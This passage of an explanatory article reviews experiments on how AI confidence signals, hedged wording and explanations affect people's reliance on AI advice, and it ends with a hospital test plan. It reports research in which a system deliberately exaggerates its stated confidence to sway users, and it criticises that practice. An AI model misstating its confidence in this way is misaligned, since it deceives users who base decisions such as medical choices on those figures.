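With the signal, doctors switch to the system's answer in 20 of the 42 disagreements instead of 28. They follow wrong advice 4 times instead of 8, so the company could truthfully advertise that its signal halves over-reliance. But they reject right advice 14 times instead of 10, so they still get 74 scans right. Relative self-reliance rises from 33% to 67%, while relative AI reliance falls from 67% to 53%.

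Accuracy alone would not show this change, which may matter. If following wrong advice does twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, the harm from these two mistakes falls from 26 units to 22. Either way, the doctors do worse than the system alone, which is right on 80 scans.

Recording people's first answers makes them think before they see the advice, and Raees and Papangelis list interventions that force such thinking among those that improve reliance. Reliance may therefore be better in such a test than in a product that shows its answer at once.

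### What the newest experiments found

*How to Manage Output Uncertainty* (Zhang and Hußmann, 2021) cites research in which showing a model's confidence was highly effective at calibrating users' trust, but newer results are less encouraging.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 200 people made decisions with an AI system's advice and rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the system was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Whether the advice was correct made less difference (5.8 against 5.7). The partial η², a measure of how much of the variation a factor explains, was 0.12 for the system's certainty and 0.03 for its correctness. Adding an explanation did not change people's confidence.

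Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a drug. The screenshot had a confidence label, a percentage, links to sources, some other indicator or no indicator. Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.8 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.6. The format of the indicator had little effect on trust, and the statistically significant differences were at most 0.16 standard deviations. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the format made no significant difference to their trust, while correctness shifted it by 1.9 standard deviations.

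These are ratings of a single screenshot, so they don't show what people would do with the answer. The researchers' eight interviews suggest that a signal can discourage people from checking an answer. One participant took "very confident" to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so there was no need to verify it.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured participants' decisions in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, along with answers from the language model GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or coloured highlighting on uncertain words.

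| Display | Agreed with the model | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% |
| One score | 66% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 67% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 73% | 65% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Highlighting made people agree with the model more often, which is the opposite of what a warning should do. People who saw the diagram searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no uncertainty information, apparently because they used the diagram in place of outside evidence. The displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers estimated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not fully explain these results. The researchers didn't record participants' first answers, so they couldn't calculate the two reliance rates.

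Only two of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people with relevant expertise, so a hospital can't assume that its doctors will react as paid online participants do. Seven of the experiments used a simulated AI system.

### When the system's confidence rubs off

Seeing a system's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from facts such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI system, then another 40 alone. The system was right 80% of the time and stated 80% confidence on average, so it was close to calibrated.

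While participants worked with the system, their average confidence in their own first answers moved towards the system's 80%. The gap between the two shrank by 0.42 standard deviations, and it was still 0.30 smaller after the system was removed. But participants working without its advice were right only 64% of the time. Most were already overconfident, though less confident than the system. Moving closer to it therefore made their calibration worse, although the signal was honest about the system.

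Telling participants after each case whether they were right weakened the effect. No group worked without the system for the whole experiment, so practice may explain part of the change, although participants' accuracy did not improve.

### Long explanations and first-person hedges

Chatbot users usually see no confidence figure and have to judge from the wording whether an answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were right. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing.

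Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them judge it. Their AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a short statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". A developer who adds explanations to help users check answers may just make the answers more persuasive.

The researchers then selected the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence: "not sure" for low, "somewhat sure" for medium and "sure" for high. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants also had to choose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and those choices were no more accurate. Few participants knew the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the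 model's answer was right 39% of the time. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can consult a better source, such as a textbook or a colleague.

The phrasing of a hedge matters too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that began in different ways:

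| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People almost entirely disregarded answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe". If a model is right 40% of the time when it uses those words, users will discard many correct answers. "Pretty sure" and "pretty certain" sound almost the same but differ by 28 percentage points, so developers should test the exact phrases their system uses.

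### What confident errors do to later trust

Even a calibrated system makes some confident errors, and users may remember them. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, one participant said that after a wrong answer marked as high confidence, "I would probably not use AI again."

In experiments reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five miscalibrated answers, particularly confident wrong ones, lowered trust over many later interactions and made people perform worse with the system. If the system was miscalibrated on only one type of question, people lost trust in it for that type. An exploratory analysis in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that after people trusted the system and did worse as a result, their trust and performance fell on the next task, although seeing the results generally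 raised both over time.

A user who stops listening after five errors may lose the benefit of hundreds of right answers. A short test will miss this, because it may end before the first confident error.

### Is an honest signal always best?

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that exaggerating a system's confidence can improve people's decisions. In their first experiments, people changed their answers in response to advice only about half the time, even though the advice was usually more accurate than they were. The researchers built a model of this behaviour and used it to choose an exaggeration, which had the form

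log-odds shown = α × honest log-odds + β

The odds here are the odds that the advice is right. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, an unaltered confidence of 60% becomes 80%, while the advice stays the same.

The study tested this on about 50 people for each of four tasks, such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. On average, half the advice was honest and half was exaggerated. Exaggeration raised accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat in Britain with two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the exaggerated figures.

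The mechanism is simple. When the user and the system disagree,

change in accuracy = extra switching × (share the system gets right − share the user gets right)

Suppose that when the system and the user disagree, the system is right 80% of the time and the user 20%, and that exaggerating the system's confidence makes the user switch to its answer in 70% of disagreements instead of 50%. The user's accuracy in these cases then rises by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 12 percentage points. But if the user is an expert who is right in 60% of disagreements and the system in 40%, the same exaggeration lowers the user's accuracy by 4 points.

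Exaggeration can also fail with ordinary users. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs with a system that was right 70% of the time:

| Average confidence stated | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 |

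People followed more advice from the overconfident system but gained less from it, because they followed more of its wrong advice. The honest system helped most. Exaggeration raised accuracy most in Vodrahalli and colleagues' art and city tasks, where the advice was right about 90% of the time, so there was less wrong advice to follow.

The most obvious objection is that exaggeration deceives users. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead people and say it is not suitable for practical use, though they also suggest that exaggeration could nudge people who don't understand what 70% means. But people use probabilities for more than choosing the more likely answer. A patient might accept a risky operation at 95% and refuse it at 80%, so a false 95% could lead them to accept an operation they would otherwise refuse. If users ignore good advice, the company can tell them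 the truth more forcefully, for example by saying, "When users disagree with this system, it is right four times out of five."

Users may also learn to discount the figures. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 people feedback and told them how the photo system's confidence was miscalibrated. The share who recognised overconfidence rose from 26% to 74%, and participants followed wrong advice less often. But they also trusted the system's predictions less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their overall results did not improve. A company caught exaggerating its system's confidence could expect the same. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual answers and didn't study how people adapt over time.

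Finally, users differ, so an exaggeration that suits the average person will harm someone who already follows the system too readily. *As Confidence Aligns* suggests adjusting the system's stated confidence for each user, for instance by showing lower figures to overconfident people. This would address the differences, but two doctors who compared results for the same scan could then find that the system had given them different figures.

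So an honest signal doesn't always produce the most accurate decisions. The gains from exaggerating it depend on the system being right in most disagreements, on users not noticing the exaggeration, and on users needing roughly the same amount of it. A deployer can rarely be sure of all three, but can try to get users' attention by changing the wording or layout without exaggerating the number.

### When the user knows something the system doesn't

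A calibrated figure is right on average over a group of cases, but the user may know that a particular case is unusual. Suppose a program examines a scan and correctly reports that 10% of patients with such scans have a disease. The doctor also knows that this patient has a symptom that, among patients with such scans, is six times as common in those with the disease as in those without it. The odds rise from 10:90 to 60:90, so the chance of disease is 40%. A doctor who accepts the program's 10% will underestimate the risk, even though the program is well calibrated.

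The doctor can make the opposite mistake by counting the same evidence twice. If the "symptom" is a dark patch on the scan that is already counted in the program's estimate, multiplying the odds by six is wrong. The signal should therefore show what the estimate is based on, for example "10%, from the scan alone".

A user's disagreement is itself evidence that the system may be wrong. In the earlier table, the system is right on 80% of scans overall, but on 86% of those where the doctor's first answer agrees with it (50 of 58) and 71% of those where it doesn't (30 of 42). A system that states 80% every time is calibrated, but its figure is too high when the doctor disagrees. If the doctor is a specialist with the patient's full history, the system could be right in fewer than half of the disagreements, and the specialist should then usually keep their first answer.

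*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers as a benchmark for such cases the performance of someone who combines the user's first answer and the system's advice in the best possible way. Given only the two answers in the table, the best rule is to follow the system every time, which gets 80 scans right. The doctors got 74 right, six fewer than the benchmark. If the benchmark is barely better than the system alone, the users' first answers add little to the system's advice, and improving the signal can't change that.

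### A test plan

A hospital that wants to introduce the program should test it with the doctors who will use it. The test should use past scans whose diagnoses are now known, along with the program's real answers, including its mistakes. The hospital should assign the doctors at random to four groups.

| Group | What doctors see | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scan only | Shows how well doctors do without the program |
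| 2 | The program's answer, after giving their own | Shows the effect of the answer |
| 3 | The answer and the confidence signal, after giving their own | Shows what the signal adds |
| 4 | The answer and the signal at once | Shows whether giving a first answer changes the result |

The hospital should also calculate how well the program would do alone. For groups 2 and 3, it should report separately how often doctors followed wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. It should break these results down by doctors' experience, since an average could hide harm to novices or specialists.

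To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 74% to 78% at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about 1,800 independent decisions per group. But decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar, so the hospital needs more of them. If each doctor judges 40 scans and the correlation between results from the same doctor is 0.05, it needs nearly three times as many decisions, or about 130 doctors per group. A hospital with fewer doctors would have to join with others or give each doctor more scans.

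Before the test, the hospital should decide how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm, and weight the errors accordingly. Doctors may take less care over old scans than over living patients, so after a good result the hospital should first run a small trial on new patients, with a second doctor checking every decision.

The test should run for weeks. Doctors should learn the true diagnoses after the same delay as in practice, because feedback changes how people use a signal. The hospital can then compare the first week with the last and see what doctors do after the program makes a confident error. At the end, all the groups should judge some scans without the program, which would show whether using it has changed their skill or their confidence in themselves.

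The hospital should write down in advance which results will stop the release. Suppose it counts a missed disease as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Per 1,000 scans, doctors working alone miss 4 diseases and raise 20 false alarms, while doctors with the program and its signal miss 7 and raise 8. Errors fall from 24 to 15, but the harm rises from the equivalent of 60 false alarms to 78, so the hospital should not release the program. It should also withhold the program if the results are too uncertain to rule out a serious increase in harm. If doctors do better with the program's answer but worse once the signal is added, the signal must be redesigned and retested before anyone uses it on patients.
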